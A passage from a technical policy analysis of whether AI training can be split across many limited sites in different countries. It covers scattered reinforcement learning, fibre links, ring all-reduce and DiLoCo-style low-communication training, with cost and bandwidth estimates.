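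The best-documented run over scattered machines is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect completed in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trusted central cluster trained a model with 32 billion weights while volunteers around the world generated the attempts it learned from. At each step, relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to send out 62 gigabytes of weights. The central cluster needed about 22 minutes per training step, and its chips were rarely idle because the volunteers worked with weights up to two steps old. Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

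INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that scattered training is feasible than that it produces a better model. Its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on a test of following instructions fell slightly. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the starting model, though they couldn't tell whether scattered training was the cause. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

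Commercial developers have since spread much larger jobs. Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor, has about a trillion weights. Ruan and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning used chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, because no single region could supply the trainer, the generators and the hundreds of thousands of simulated workspaces in which the model practised. The job also kept running when some of these services failed. An approved developer facing a site limit would have a similar reason to spread its generators.

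The trainer still needs chips close together, and even projects built around scattered computing keep it in one place. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform where independent machines generate the attempts and a central trainer makes all the adjustments. A limited site can host the trainer only if the trainer's share of the computation is small enough. In INTELLECT-2, that share was a little under a fifth. In the example with ten equal sites, each site supplies a tenth of the computation, so a trainer like INTELLECT-2's would need two sites and a fast link between them. The trainer would fit on one site if generation used at least nine times as much computation as training.

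If generators are spread across countries, each host country would have a nearly current copy of the model on its soil. Delayed or compressed updates change how the weights arrive, but *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that every generator in systems such as INTELLECT-2 still ends up with the full set. Some training methods also allow little delay. For example, when a larger model trains a small one by correcting its answers, those answers should come from the small model's latest version.

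### Synthetic data and small experiments

Generating synthetic data requires very little communication between sites. A site loads a finished model once and uses it to write problems, solutions or rewritten text for later training. The model's weights don't change, so the site has nothing to synchronise and only needs to send out text. Prime Intellect produced a dataset called SYNTHETIC-2 on scattered machines. Epoch AI notes that this project even split the model by layers, so that no machine had to hold all of it.

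The small experiments that developers use to refine a training recipe are just as easy to spread across sites. Each one fits within one site, and researchers need only the results. A regime could split a hundred experiments among ten sites and lose almost nothing except some time spent copying data.

### How much of the work tolerates distance?

How much a site limit harms a programme depends on how the programme divides its computation among these stages. Public evidence is thin, but it suggests that pretraining's share is shrinking. Cursor disclosed that it spent more computation on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, an earlier version of its model, than went into pretraining the base model, according to a second-hand account in Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Epoch AI expects much of the capacity of a future ten-gigawatt cluster to go to generating synthetic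 data and reinforcement learning attempts. A project like Composer could therefore do most of its work on sites with modest links, but a project pretraining a frontier model from scratch could not.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because it involves generating text one token at a time, during which chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as many chips for the same FLOP per second. If a regime sets its site limit by assuming that a host would use a seized site for pretraining, an approved job consisting mostly of reinforcement learning could need about twice as many sites as its FLOP total implies.

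### How small can a site be?

The methods that tolerate distance best still require each site to hold at least one working copy of the model. A site that generates text can be very small. Prime Intellect runs a copy of GLM-5.2 on 32 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is only twice the 16 H100-equivalents at which the MIRI draft would require registration. With enough compression, a model can run on even less hardware. Kryś and colleagues point out that one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, though it would generate attempts slowly.

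Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the chips must also store gradients and the optimiser's records of past updates. Prime Intellect used 64 H200s for the copy of GLM-5.2 being trained. The full reinforcement learning set-up for GLM-5, including both trainer and generators, took 224. Either would fit many times over in a site with 16,000 H100-equivalents.

Larger models raise the minimum number of chips that must be close together. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store two versions of the weight, its gradient, and two running averages. Prime Intellect's 64 chips provide about 11 bytes per weight, so some recipes need less. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. At 16 bytes per weight, a rack of 72 could hold the training copy of a model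 with about 1.3 trillion weights. The rack's 16-bit computing speed equals that of about 290 H100s.

| Model | Smallest training site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 0.8 trillion weights | 64 H200s, in use | 64 |
| 1.3 trillion weights | 1 Rubin rack, calculated | 290 |
| 10 trillion weights | 8 Rubin racks, calculated | 2,300 |
| 72 trillion weights | 56 Rubin racks, calculated | 16,000 |

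The last row is Epoch AI's hypothetical model for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. One training copy would fill a site at the example's limit. Real sites would need somewhat more than the calculated figures, because chips must also store intermediate results. Prime Intellect finds that these results take up more memory than the weights when inputs exceed 131,000 tokens.

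At today's scale, the example's limit would leave plenty of memory for a training copy of a model, and the difficulty is speed. Memory would become the obstacle if the regime kept tightening the limit while models grew. To preserve a breakout window of 180 days, the regime would have to lower the example's limit to 1,800 H100-equivalents after two years, and a site of that size couldn't hold a training copy of a 10-trillion-weight model.

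A project could still use such sites by giving each one only some of the model's layers, which is pipeline parallelism over a long link. As models get wider, this requires less communication relative to computation, because doubling the width doubles the data sent between layers for each token but quadruples the arithmetic within them. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a startup, has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, after compressing the numbers that pass between layers by up to a hundredfold. That model is about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2.

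## Can fibre links make several limited sites work as one?

Several small sites can train a model almost as fast as one large site if they have enough dedicated fibre between them. The sites use data parallelism and combine their gradients after every batch. In the example with ten sites in ten countries, each link would have to carry about 100 terabits per second, half the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Companies have trained models this way across several data centres, but none has reported doing so across national borders.

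Engineers call this synchronous training, because no site starts the next batch until all of them have the same new weights. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) recommends keeping training as close to synchronous as possible, even over long distances. Exchanging results less often saves bandwidth but changes the calculation, which may affect the model's quality.

### How the sites combine their gradients

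Suppose ten equal sites share a batch of 100 million tokens. Each site runs 10 million tokens through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient. The sites add up the ten gradients, and each then makes the same adjustment to its own copy. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. A developer can therefore use a training recipe that worked at one site without the split making the model worse. Every host country also has a complete, current copy of the model within its borders.

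In a ring exchange, each site communicates only with its two neighbours. This avoids sending every gradient to a central site, whose links would have to carry all the traffic. In the version that Epoch AI describes, the software splits the gradient into as many parts as there are sites, and each site collects one part. For the part that site 5 collects, two running totals start on the opposite side of the ring and travel towards site 5, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Each site along the way adds its own numbers. Site 5 completes the sum and sends it back out in both directions. The other nine parts travel round the ring at the same time, so all the links stay busy.

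With M sites, each link carries (M − 1) ÷ M of the gradient in each direction, which is 90 per cent with ten sites and 96 per cent with 23. No link has to carry more than one full gradient each way, however many sites join.

The time this takes has two parts, which Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write as a sum:

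**time = data ÷ bandwidth + distance ÷ speed of light in the fibre**

The first part is the time the sender needs to put all the data on the line, which more bandwidth shortens. The second is the signal's travel time, which doesn't depend on bandwidth. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in ordinary glass fibre, so every 1,000 kilometres adds 5 milliseconds. Newer hollow-core fibres reduce this delay by a third. In the ring exchange, the relevant distance is one full circuit, because each part of the gradient travels halfway round and back.

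The sites can do some of this sending while they are still computing. They calculate the gradient from the last layer backwards, so they can start sending the last layer's numbers while they work on the earlier layers. The calculations below ignore this overlap, so they overstate the delay.

### How large can a batch be?

The sites exchange gradients once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. The critical batch size limits how far a developer can take this. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of small models and found that a simple formula describes the trade-off fairly well:

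**data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a model needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given quality. Doubling the batch size from there raises the data needed by 50 per cent but cuts the number of updates by only a quarter.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports this, finding that the number of updates needed at each batch size depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on model size. Larger datasets therefore allow larger batches, which helps projects that split large jobs.

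Epoch AI extrapolates the rule to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens and gets a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. By the same rule, the ten-site job, which would use about 83 trillion tokens, has a critical batch size of around 220 million tokens. Both figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. One of the larger models tested had 3.3 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens, less than an eight-hundredth of the data in the ten-site job.

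Large batches therefore require more training data, an effect that measuring waiting time would miss. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. If the ten-site project used 100 million instead, the formula implies that it would need about 13 per cent more data to reach the same quality. A single large site could more easily use the smaller batch because its exchanges are faster. The ten sites could use it too, but they would need more bandwidth.

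The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Developers therefore start with small batches and enlarge them. Scattered sites lose a larger share of their time in this early phase, but most of the training uses the full batch size.

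### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI designed a network for a training job of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to find out whether a developer that couldn't get 10 gigawatts of power in one place could gather it from many. The design puts a data centre next to each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre links the sites. Together they hold about 3.7 million chips, which could finish the job in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

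The model has 72 trillion weights and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million updates, and the arithmetic for each takes 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed the exchanges to lengthen the run by at most 5 per cent, or five days, so each exchange must finish in about a quarter of a second.

Distance takes up little of that time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, and the switches at each site add about 28 microseconds. Sending the data takes longer. The gradient consists of 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI assumes that each link can carry 6 petabits per second in each direction, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable. At that rate, sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

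This much bandwidth is cheap on land because most of the expense is digging the trench. Epoch AI estimates that burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, while the 120 pairs of fibres inside it cost $6,700. The whole ring would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The total of about $410 million is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, which excludes more than $150 billion for the racks of chips.

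The 5 per cent covers only the time spent on exchanges, not the extra training data that large batches require. The design uses batches at the critical size, where the formula from Bergsma and colleagues implies training on twice the minimum amount of data. A single 10-gigawatt site would have much the same problem, since it would also need large batches to keep millions of chips busy.

### A ring through ten countries

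The ten-site job is much smaller, but its sites are farther apart. Suppose the model has 5 trillion weights and uses 1 trillion for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers 83 trillion tokens, or 833,000 batches of 100 million. Finishing in 100 days allows 10.4 seconds per batch. Ten sites at the limit need 9.3 seconds for the arithmetic, which leaves about one second for the exchange, the same tenth of the time that the original example allowed for splitting the job.

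The gradient consists of 5 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 80 terabits. At 100 terabits per second, sending it takes 0.8 seconds. A ring 20,000 kilometres long adds 0.1 seconds, for a total of 0.9 seconds. Like Epoch AI's calculation, this one treats each link as if it carried the full gradient.

| | Epoch AI's design | Ten-country example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ring | 4,800 km | 20,000 km |
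| Arithmetic per batch | 4.8 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 1,150 terabits | 80 terabits |
| Bandwidth of each link, each way | 6,000 terabits per second | 100 terabits per second |
| Delay from data volume | 0.19 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Delay from distance | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Exchange compared with arithmetic | 4.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

The distance between sites matters little. A ring of 40,000 kilometres, as long as the equator, would add only another tenth of a second, and the job would still barely finish on time. A regime could therefore choose host countries almost entirely on political grounds, provided that cables with enough capacity could reach them.

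Bandwidth matters much more, as the next table shows. In the last column, the job can use as many sites as it needs to finish within 100 days.

| Bandwidth of each link (terabits per second) | Exchange time | Length of the run with ten sites | Sites needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.3 seconds | 122 days | 14 |
| 50 | 1.7 seconds | 106 days | 11 |
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 99 days | 10 |
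| 200 | 0.5 seconds | 95 days | 10 |
| 400 | 0.3 seconds | 93 days | 10 |

On land, 100 terabits per second is a modest requirement. By Epoch AI's figures, two pairs of fibres can carry it, and eight pairs can carry 400. Undersea cables have much less spare capacity. The MAREA cable can carry 200 terabits per second, so the project would need half of such a cable for 100 terabits per second and two cables for 400. A ring that includes two continents has to cross the ocean twice, which doubles those amounts. Existing cables carry other traffic, so the project would probably have to lay some of its own.

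An ordinary internet connection would be far too slow for this. At 10 gigabits per second, one exchange would take more than two hours and the run would last over 200 years.

The capacity each link needs also grows with the job. The approved job described earlier grew 25-fold in two years to stay at the frontier. If that growth came from making the model and the dataset each five times larger, and the batch grew with the square root of the dataset, the time per update would fall from 10.4 seconds to 4.6 while the gradient grew to 400 terabits. To keep exchanges within a tenth of the time, each link would then need about 1,100 terabits per second, more than five MAREA cables can carry. About five times that capacity is feasible on land, as the 23-site design shows, but probably not between continents.

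### What companies have done

Google has the longest public record of synchronous training across data centres. Its first report, *Gemini* (2023), describes training Gemini Ultra on groups of Google's own chips in several data centres. Each group split a copy of the model among its chips and exchanged gradients with the other groups, an arrangement called data parallelism. Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach for a later generation, with several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres.

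These runs show that the method works for leading models, but probably only over short distances. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 chips were in two to four neighbouring buildings. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing capacity than any one cluster had, so OpenAI had to train it on several. *GPT 4.5*, a web page that collects these remarks, doesn't give the distance between the clusters. 吕 reported that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra at a single site in Texas in 2026.

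The best evidence about distance comes from NVIDIA. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then moved half the work to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96 per cent of the original speed, and utilisation fell from 51 per cent to 49.

The software reduced traffic on the long link by combining gradients in three steps. The chips in each data centre first added up their gradients, so that each chip held one portion of the local total. Chips with matching portions then exchanged them between the two cities. Finally, the chips in each data centre shared the completed portions with each other. The software also split the long-distance messages into chunks and sent them while the chips kept calculating. The test involved only two sites and about a fiftieth of the capacity in the ten-country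 example, so it does not show how well the method would work across ten sites.

A simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fibre manufacturer Corning, gives a far less favourable result. They modelled two data centres training a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. Increasing the distance between the centres from 300 metres to 1,000 kilometres made training take about 26 times as long with H100s and about four times as long with the older, slower A100s. They conclude that the best distance is between 10 and 100 kilometres, and that hollow-core fibre would help most in that range.

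The two results probably differ because the simulated data centres synchronise layer by layer, so the delay from distance occurs many times in every batch. If the ten-country project waited for a full trip round the ring after each of 100 layers, each batch would take ten seconds longer and the run would take roughly twice as long. Sending the gradients in a continuous stream adds only a tenth of a second per batch. Long-distance training therefore depends on software designed for it as well as on good cables.

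Microsoft is building for this kind of work on a larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centres in those two places, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network, some of it new and some already owned. It plans to add more sites and have them work together on one job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that this is because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any one facility.

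Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft has trained across the two sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, suggested that nobody else had yet reached the scale that requires training across regions. The network is strong evidence that Microsoft expects the method to work, but it doesn't show how much speed a frontier run would lose.

Smaller customers can now buy a similar connection. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes Continuum, a WhiteFiber system that joins two data centres over 83 kilometres of fibre at 136 terabits per second. WEKA supplies the system's storage. A signal's round trip takes 0.9 milliseconds, close to the physical minimum of about 0.83. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that WhiteFiber put the system on sale in October 2026.

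Continuum already has more bandwidth than each link in the ten-country example needs, though over a much shorter distance. Its six pairs of fibre each carry about 23 terabits per second, less than half of what Epoch AI assumed. At Continuum's rate, the 23-site design would need about 265 pairs instead of 120. The extra fibre would cost about $40 million, which hardly weakens the case for building on land.

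### What the network estimate leaves out

The 23-site network looks cheap partly because its sites are so large. At $53,000 per kilometre, burying a 20,000-kilometre ring would cost about $1.1 billion if all of it ran over land. The ten sites would cost about $5.3 billion at Colossus 2's price per H100-equivalent. Fibre would add about a fifth to the project's cost, compared with a small fraction of 1 per cent in Epoch AI's design when the chips are included. Lowering the site limit would make the network even more expensive relative to the sites. Renting existing fibre could reduce the cost, and long sea crossings could greatly raise or lower it.

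Epoch AI also leaves out amplifiers, which boost the signal, but estimates that they would add less than $5 million. Permits are likely to be a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects them to be complex even for a cable between American states. A ring through ten countries needs permission from all ten and from any other country on the route. Members of a pooled regime could commit in the treaty to granting these permits, but the treaty wouldn't bind a transit country that hadn't joined.

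Splitting a job also creates more ways for it to stop. In synchronous training, every site has to wait for the slowest. If each of ten sites were unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be available at once only about 90 per cent of the time. Google sees hardware failures several times an hour in its largest runs, according to *Gemini 2.5*, and has built software that tolerates them. A ten-site project would need software that can drop a whole site, share its work among the others and readmit it later.

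Brief network faults can be as disruptive as long ones. In *ScaleAcross*, Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) warn that standard routing systems can take several seconds to notice a broken link and reroute traffic. That delay is shorter than one update, but a failure in the middle of an exchange can slow the whole run or even make it collapse. They propose adding a protocol that detects faults within milliseconds. They also note that routing systems sometimes send several large streams down the same path while other paths stay idle, so a link may deliver less than its rated bandwidth.

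A cut cable can take far longer to fix, especially at sea, where the repair needs a ship. If one link in the ring breaks, the sites still form a chain, and the software only has to reorganise the route. The exchange takes about as long as before because each remaining link carries one full gradient each way. A second break, whether accidental or made on purpose by a host, would split the sites into two groups that can't train together, and at least some sites would have to stop.

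Extra bandwidth also gives the project spare time to absorb the loss of a site. With 100 terabits per second, the ten-country project could lose one site for about two weeks and still finish within 100 days, compared with about ten weeks at 400 terabits per second. A returning site would need a copy of the current weights and optimiser state. At 16 bytes per weight, this would take about six seconds to send over a 100-terabit-per-second link.

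## How much is lost when sites exchange updates only occasionally?

Sites that exchange updates only occasionally, instead of after every batch, need far less bandwidth, but the finished model is usually slightly worse for the same amount of computation. The best evidence suggests that a project with about ten large sites would need 10 to 15 per cent more computation to make up the difference. A more pessimistic reading of earlier experiments puts the figure above 50 per cent. In the ten-country example, each link would have to carry 1 or 2 terabits per second instead of 100, so the project could probably rent capacity on existing undersea cables.

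Most of this work builds on a method from 2023 called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training.

### How DiLoCo works

Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps, H. During these steps it works just as a single-site developer would. An algorithm called the inner optimiser turns each gradient into a small change to the weights. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved. If θ stands for the shared starting weights and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at each of M sites after H steps, the average difference is

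**Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M**

A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights:

**new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)**

Every site copies the new weights and starts another H steps.

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from the shared weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.94 and 0.98. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, so Δ is their average, 0.04, and the new shared weight is 0.96, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which means it keeps a running total of recent differences. A weight that has moved in the same direction for several rounds therefore moves further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments at Google, momentum greatly improved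 the model compared with simple averaging.

Exchanging results once every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small reduction in performance.

Some reduction is hard to avoid. Unlike sites that exchange gradients after every batch, DiLoCo's sites are each training a slightly different model after the first step. The copies drift apart, and some of their changes cancel out when averaged. Douillard and colleagues found that the changes from separate sites were almost at right angles to each other. Averaging M changes of equal length at right angles gives a result only 1 ÷ √M as long, which is about a third of the original length with ten sites and a sixteenth with 250.

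Google's remedy is to average the lengths and directions of the updates separately, so the combined update stays as long as the individual ones. In a test with 16 copies of a model with 2 billion weights, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

### Sending the model in pieces

In basic DiLoCo, the sites train for H steps without using the links between them, then stop training while the whole model crosses the network. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, splits the weights into fragments and sends each on its own schedule. The sites keep training while they wait for the merged version of a fragment to come back. Google's 2026 experiments used 24 fragments, exchanged each one every 24 steps and allowed two steps for the round trip, so each site sent one fragment and received another at every step.

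In Google's version, a merged fragment overwrites the site's own copy when it arrives, including any changes the site made while the data was travelling. Losing the changes from two steps out of 24 seems to do little harm, but longer delays are riskier. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Streaming DiLoCo saw negligible harm with delays of up to five steps.

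Several variants try to give each exchange a full round of H training steps to finish. Delayed DiLoCo applies the average difference from the previous round, which is out of date by then, and the model learns less well. Eager DiLoCo updates each site's own contribution to that average, which helps but lets the copies drift apart. LACCO keeps two sets of weights and trains one while the differences for the other are in transit. It reached the lowest loss (a measure of prediction error) of the methods that allow a full round for the exchange. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested it with up to 500 million weights and 16 copies. A project with dedicated fibre wouldn't need such long delays, as the ten-country example shows.

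### What the ten-country links would carry

If the 5-trillion-weight model is split into 24 fragments and the ten sites exchange each fragment once every 24 steps, each site sends and receives a twenty-fourth of the model at every step, or 3.3 terabits at 16 bits per weight. The schedule allows 10.4 seconds per step, so the traffic averages about 0.3 terabits per second in each direction.

| Method | Bandwidth of each link (terabits per second, each way) |
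|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch, slowing the run by a tenth | 100 |
| Basic DiLoCo every 24 steps, slowing the run by a tenth | 3.2 |
| Streaming DiLoCo every 24 steps, average traffic | 0.3 |
| The same with 4 bits per weight | 0.08 |

The sites send 24 times less data and have a whole step to send each fragment, instead of less than a second. Google's simulation supports the estimate. For a model with 5 billion weights in eight data centres, with five seconds of computing per step, Douillard and colleagues calculate that 0.59 gigabits per second would keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. Scaling the 0.59 figure up to the ten-country model and its longer steps again gives about 0.3 terabits per second.

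A real link would need some spare capacity, because each fragment has to reach the other sites and return in merged form within two steps, or about 19 seconds. At 1 terabit per second, the data takes 3.3 seconds in each direction, which leaves about 12 seconds to wait for late sites. A site rejoining after a long outage needs more bandwidth. By Google's formula, it has to receive three times the size of the model within 24 steps to avoid delaying the others, which adds about 1.1 terabits per second. A link of 2 terabits per second would cover all of this and use 1 per cent of the MAREA cable's capacity.

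The saving matters even more for larger jobs. Two years on, exchanging updates after every batch would require about 1,100 terabits per second between continents, while the streaming version would average 3.6.

Compression can reduce the traffic further, up to a point. In a Google test on a model with 2 billion weights, sending the differences at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the loss on held-out data by only 0.09 per cent. Using 2 bits badly damaged the model, raising the loss by 32 per cent.

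With 4-bit compression and 500 steps between exchanges, the ten-country job could almost run over an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second. Each exchange would take 33 minutes, and the run would need about 1,700 of them. Even if every site stopped computing during each exchange, the exchanges would add only 39 days to 90 days of computing. But no one has shown that a model with trillions of weights would train well with exchanges this rare.

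### Coping with slow and missing sites

Basic DiLoCo and the streaming version both need every site to take part in every exchange, so the slowest link limits the speed of each exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues warn in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) that one failed link can abort an exchange among all the sites. They propose averaging the weights of all the sites in the background and adding quick exchanges between random pairs. With ten sites, one round of pairing should cut the squared distance between the sites' copies of the model and their average to about 44 per cent of its previous value. A missed exchange leaves the copies slightly further apart, but training continues. In tests on slow networks, using models with up to about a billion weights, chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well.

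Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, instead uses a central synchroniser, which holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors. (It could also serve as a point of control over the run.) Google calls each group of chips that trains its own copy of the model a learner, and in a pooled regime each site could be one learner. Learners never wait for each other. They report how many steps and tokens they have completed, and when a fragment is due the synchroniser proceeds as follows:

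1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that slower learners can join.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and combines their changes, giving more weight to those that have done more work.
4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all the learners.

Each learner is weighted by the number of tokens it has processed since the last exchange, multiplied by its tokens per step. If half of a site's chips are broken and it takes its usual number of steps with half as many tokens in each, it counts for a quarter as much as a healthy site. If it instead takes half as many full-sized steps, it counts for half as much.

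The extra waiting time is essential. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on eight learners with two kinds of chip, one 18 per cent slower than the other, and added further random variation in speed.

| Rule for the synchroniser | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed when one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
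| Proceed when one has reported, after a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Decoupled DiLoCo would help a project whose sites are sometimes unavailable. If each of ten sites is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, a run that needs all ten loses about a tenth of its time. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other nine sites keep training when one is down, so the run loses about 1 per cent of its computing capacity.

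Sites could also join for part of a run, which might suit states willing to lend chips only for limited periods. Google began one run with four learners and at times increased the number to 16. The run took 62 per cent of the time that four learners would have needed, compared with a best possible result of 50 per cent. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 per cent of that time.

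### What Google ran and what it simulated

Google's results come from a mixture of real training and simulation, and its most striking figures depend on simulated failures.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model as good? | Real training with eight learners, up to 9 billion weights | Nearly equal average scores |
| Does distance slow it down? | Real training of a 12-billion-weight model across the United States | About the same speed as in one data centre |
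| Does it withstand chip failures? | Simulated failures of up to 2.4 million chips, imposed on real training of small models | 88% useful time with 1.2 million chips, against 58% for ordinary training |
| How much bandwidth does it need? | Calculation | About a sixtieth as much as data parallelism |

In the failure tests, the team assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means that one of 1.2 million chips fails every 26 seconds. A simulator produced a schedule of failures, and the team trained a real model with 5 billion weights on at most a few thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever a failure was scheduled. Ordinary training, in a form that can continue with fewer chips, did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for training with eight learners. The two models scored about the same on text, 69.7 and 69.8.

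At 150,000 chips, close to the number in the ten-site example, the simulated figures were 88 per cent for ordinary training and 98 per cent for eight learners. The gap depends heavily on the failure rate Google assumed for the experiment.

The test across regions used eight learners spread over the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, with no extra bandwidth. Data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same links. Google concedes the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large run would reserve bandwidth in advance. Google reports the speed of this run but no benchmark scores, so the evidence that distance doesn't slow training and the evidence that quality is maintained come from different experiments.

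### What the near-equal scores are worth in computation

A small drop in a benchmark average can mean a sizeable loss, because raising the score by one point takes a lot of extra computation. Google used about 3.5 times as much computation for the model with 9 billion weights as for the one with 5 billion, and the text average under ordinary training rose by 5.3 points, so each point took about 27 per cent more computation. The last two columns of the next table use the same reasoning to show how much more computation Decoupled DiLoCo would have needed to match each score from ordinary training.

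| Weights | Text: ordinary, eight learners | Images: ordinary, eight learners | Extra computation, text | Extra computation, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1, 54.4 | 38.2, 37.6 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 billion | 62.5, 62.8 | 49.3, 47.2 | −7% | 47% |
| 9 billion | 67.8, 68.0 | 56.2, 55.3 | −5% | 18% |

The six figures average about 13 per cent, but they vary too much for any single one to be informative. Chance also affects a comparison between two runs. For example, Google trained a model with 5 billion weights using Decoupled DiLoCo. After identical further training, it scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, while the ordinary model scored 23.8. On a test of knowledge, the DiLoCo model scored 18.6 and the ordinary model 21.4. Exchanging updates less often is unlikely to have made the model that much better at mathematics.

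Douillard and colleagues conclude that their method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow. The text scores fit this, but the image scores show no clear trend.

The evidence on longer training is more consistent. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, the model with 2 billion weights did slightly worse when trained on 26 billion tokens, about the same on 260 billion, and better on both text and images with 1.3 trillion. The ten-country job would use 83 tokens per active weight, which is between the 13 and 130 tokens per weight used in the first two runs. If the pattern held at that scale, the loss from ten sites would be small.

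### How the loss grows with the number of sites

The loss grows with the number of sites because more copies of the model drift apart. Using measurements by Charles and colleagues (2025) of how DiLoCo performs with models of different sizes, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing by that factor with each eightfold increase in sites, ten sites would need 1.6 times as much computation as one, 250 sites would need 2.9 times as much, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

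*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million weights. With total computation held constant, the finished model got worse as the number of copies grew. The paper also cites earlier findings that the model gets worse with more steps between exchanges. With only a few copies, though, DiLoCo can do better than ordinary training, so Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 may overstate the loss if its baseline is DiLoCo on a single site.

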